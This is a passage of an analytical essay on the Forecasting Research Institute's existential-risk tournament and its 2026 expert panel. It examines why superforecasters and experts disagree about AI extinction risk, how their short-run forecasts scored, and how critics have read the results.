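The evidence on worldviews comes mainly from what participants wrote and said. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They thought a long series of things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone. The concerned group reasoned from the example of humans, whose arrival led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They thought people would survive something more intelligent than themselves only if a long series of things went right.

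These starting points are different base rates, and they can produce very different estimates before anyone considers any facts about AI. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, without dying out. That record alone suggests a chance of extinction of around 1 in 3,000 per century, or 0.03%, not far from the sceptics' median. Someone who starts from the extinction of mammoths and giant sloths will get a far higher base rate.

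In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and pathogens, though these threats have little to do with each other. This suggests that the disagreement goes beyond AI. Karger favors the explanation that people hold a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. He also mentions that someone might expect AI to make the other dangers worse, in which case a single belief about AI would raise every estimate. He says the data cannot rule out that some people are simply too gloomy or too cheerful.

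"Worldview" is still close to a label for whatever the other three hypotheses do not explain. Karger says it is much harder to study with data, and Rosenberg and his co-authors write that they do not know why the groups reason so differently. For worldview to explain the gap, researchers would need to measure it without asking about AI and show that it predicts people's answers about AI. A good candidate from Karger is whether people think the world came close to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. At the time of the interview, he hoped to study this in later work.

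It would also help to break the idea into parts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. In FRI's project, definitions mattered fairly little. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%. Values don't seem to have divided the groups much either, since one sceptic called a 1% risk high and another thought risks of 1% and 25% should lead to the same policies.

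That leaves beliefs about facts and causes, and neither group was united on those. Ten participants thought a year of explosive economic growth by 2070 would be a sign of more danger, and eight thought it would be a sign of less. Both answers were common in the concerned group, which we would not expect if the dispute were between two opposed worldviews. The choice of base rate is more specific than a worldview, and new information can change it. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arrived.

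## Which group to trust and how the forecasts have held up

After the debate, the experts' median estimate of the risk from AI was eight times the superforecasters', so anyone who needs a figure still has to decide whose to use. Rodriguez asked Karger about this in 2024. She told him that before seeing the results she would have favoured the superforecasters, because they have practice at thinking in probabilities. When their estimates came out lower than her own, she leaned towards the experts, but she distrusted that reaction. Rodriguez and Harris list "which group Ezra puts the most weight on" among the episode's topics, but Karger declined to pick one when she asked him.

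Karger makes a case for trusting each group. The superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but only over short periods and in what he calls regular times. The experts may be the better guide if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. Karger resists settling on a figure between the two groups' forecasts of 0.38% and 3%, because both could be too high or both too low. The forecasts are also hard to check, because if none of the rare events happens, nobody can say which forecaster was right. Karger says he holds fairly strong views on these risks himself and that the tournament hardly changed them.

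Accurate forecasters do not all give low estimates of AI risk. One reader of the results noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record in public contests, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford both give higher estimates than the average superforecaster. Both had done unusually well in Scott Alexander's yearly prediction contest, and Karger may have too. This is weak evidence, because the list is short and the people on it belong to overlapping communities.

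### When the choice changes the decision

Karger advises working through a decision twice, once with each group's figure. If 0.3% and 3% lead to the same policy, people don't need to choose between them. If the figures lead to different policies, he thinks people should be less confident in the policy.

His example is Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which uses XPT forecasts about engineered pandemics. Clancy uses an economic model to weigh the gains in health and income from faster science against the harm that new biological capabilities could do. Faster science is clearly worth having if he sets aside the small chance that such a capability ends civilisation, but when he includes that chance, the answer depends on which group's forecasts he uses and how much he values the distant future.

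This helps less when the decision does change. A funder in Clancy's position learns that the answer is fragile but still has to fund the science or not, and waiting is also a choice. One way to go further is to ask how much weight on the experts would tip the decision. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost only if the chance of extinction from AI is above 1%, and suppose that one of the two medians is right. If *w* is the probability that it is the experts', the overall chance in per cent is

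3*w* + 0.38(1 − *w*).

This passes 1% when *w* is about 0.24, so someone who is three-quarters convinced that the superforecasters are right should still take the precaution. Deciding whether to take it is easier than deciding which group to trust, but this calculation doesn't account for Karger's warning that both could be wrong.

The method of combining the forecasts matters too. A plain average of the two medians is 1.7%, more than four times the superforecasters' figure. A geometric mean, which treats the gap as a ratio, gives 1.1%. A precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1.5% would therefore be justified under the plain average but not under the geometric mean.

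Karger also suggests that the two groups might agree on what to do. He imagines both answering "of course" if asked whether there should be a liability regime for AI systems. The XPT did not test this. Both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided extra money among the risks, but they could still disagree about how much to spend on it or how much growth to give up.

### The first 38 answers

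Rodriguez pressed Karger to bet on which group would turn out more accurate. Karger expected the results to be "muddled", with each group ahead on some questions, and thought the experts might do better on AI. He already had a hint of this from forecasts of how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters had expected $35 million and the experts about $65 million. Karger thought both figures would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'.

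The Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* in September 2025, with results for 38 questions. Overall, the results were as muddled as Karger had predicted. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, with an average score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

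The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
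| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The four outcomes were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, someone who began by trusting the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by odds of only between 2 and 4 to 1. If the outcomes had been independent, the ratios would have multiplied to odds of about 65 to 1. Neither group thought any of these results more likely than not.

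On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters on AI, where they were closer to the truth. Their better results there may partly reflect a habit, common among specialists, of expecting a lot from their own field. This weakens the argument that experts see fast change coming sooner, since they also predicted fast change in climate technology that did not come.

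Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. These results don't transfer easily to extinction, because there is no trend to extend and no one would be alive to see the no-change rule fail.

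### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the 3% estimate to the 0.38% estimate, or the reverse.

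A moderate link between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk could easily have gone undetected, so the failure to find one does not show that the two figures are equally plausible or that forecasting skill has nothing to do with judging extinction. Each participant answered only some of the questions, so luck affected the scores a good deal, and this weakens any correlation with them. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If that share is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 will show up as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that counts as significant with 169 participants.

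Karger had expected a "muddy picture" for a different reason. The short-run questions tracked narrow indicators, such as the cost of a training run, while the risk over eighty years depends on how the technology spreads and how regulators respond. Even a perfect measure of forecasters' skill on the short-run questions might be a poor guide to their skill on the long-run ones. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would show who was right.

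More forecasts can be scored in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome very likely. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction, which would be a more relevant test than the one it has been able to run so far.

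### The 2026 panel

In FRI's more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), superforecasters expect faster AI progress than experts do, the reverse of 2022. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence is three years earlier than the experts'. They also expect AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030.

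The superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity, a "technology of the century", scores 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap roughly halved in nine months. The gap on extinction from AI had also roughly halved during the XPT, but that was because the experts moved towards the superforecasters, who moved slightly away from them.

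Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. They expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Josh Rosenberg of FRI has written that he is underwhelmed by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. FRI is using the panel to look for individuals who do better, and he wants to recruit more people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so that they can compete with the other forecasters.

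The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered the dangers of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also agreed on a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. This agreement is notable because Karger had described regulation as one of the things XPT participants really disagreed about, although a single restricted release would be enough for the forecast event to occur.

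Someone can think an event that kills 50 people is likely and that the XPT's catastrophe, which would kill over 800 million, is very unlikely. A higher forecast for the smaller event therefore would not show that superforecasters are now the more worried group. They are also more optimistic about AI overall, with about 70% expecting it to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

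LEAP asked people about a catastrophe of the XPT's size, but asked them to assume a particular pace of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The XPT's experts gave 12% in 2022 without any such assumption. If slow and rapid progress are the two extremes, a consistent forecaster's overall estimate must lie between 2% and 10%, which is lower than in 2022. The fall may come from a change of panel rather than a change of mind, because LEAP draws on leading scientists, company staff, policy researchers and economists, while many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism. FRI's highlights from this wave give no matching figures for superforecasters, and neither wave's highlights repeat the XPT's question about extinction, so they don't show whether the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters'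 0.38% has closed.

### How critics have read the results

Scott Alexander's estimate of the danger was well above both groups' medians when he wrote about the tournament in July 2023. He asked whether someone may still disagree after seeing the combined judgement of experts and proven forecasters. One compromise he considered was to act on the panel's view, as a good citizen would, while still stating one's own estimate. If everyone instead moved their stated estimates towards the panel's, a reader who later combined them would count the panel's view several times. The compromise works best when the panel has one view, but here the experts and superforecasters disagreed, so anyone following it would still have to choose between them.

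Dylan Matthews took up the same problem two years later in Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025). François Chollet, a researcher known for doubting bold predictions about AI, had come to expect general intelligence sooner, while the equally well-informed podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had become more pessimistic that models would soon learn on the job as people do. Matthews considers FRI's work one of the most promising ways to settle such disputes. The claim in the headline that the experts "were all wrong" is fair about the direction of their errors on AI but overstates the size, since giving a 43.5% chance to something that then happens is not much of a mistake.

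Another complaint is that superforecasters defer to one another. If so, their median reflects fewer independent opinions than the group's size suggests. When the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.3, the XPT's 89 superforecasters would together be about as reliable as three independent forecasters, and so would its 30 or so AI experts.

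The critic who suggested that superforecasters were deferring to each other pointed to the forecasts of training costs, which looked far too low. Some participants had argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for years and that recent increases could not last. But the experts began well above the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters rose only a little. That looks more like experts deferring to superforecasters, and it moved the experts away from what Karger thought the true answer would be. FRI's accuracy results are also evidence against simple copying, because the median improved on the typical individual's forecast by more than it would have if participants had just copied one another.

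Academic reviewers concentrated on method. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2024. It also had the AI model Claude write *Deep Analysis*, which compares the reviews with the 2025 journal article. *Deep Analysis* lists data sharing, the framing of the questions and the choice of experts among the points raised. Claude also judged that the article had not taken up a request for more statistical inference. More of it would help readers, who often confuse FRI's confidence intervals with the forecasters' own uncertainty. The intervals show how much a group's median might shift with a different sample of similar people, and they can be narrow even when every forecaster in the group is very unsure.

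Other readers object when people cite the tournament as if it were new. One downvoted an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum for calling it "recent" and recommended the later AI Impacts survey, where the mean estimate of the risk was 16.2%. The reader was right to object to "recent", because the forecasts closed before ChatGPT came out, and FRI's own write-ups state the closing date. But a minority of very high answers pulls up the survey's mean, and the question covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. The median answer to the same question was 5%.
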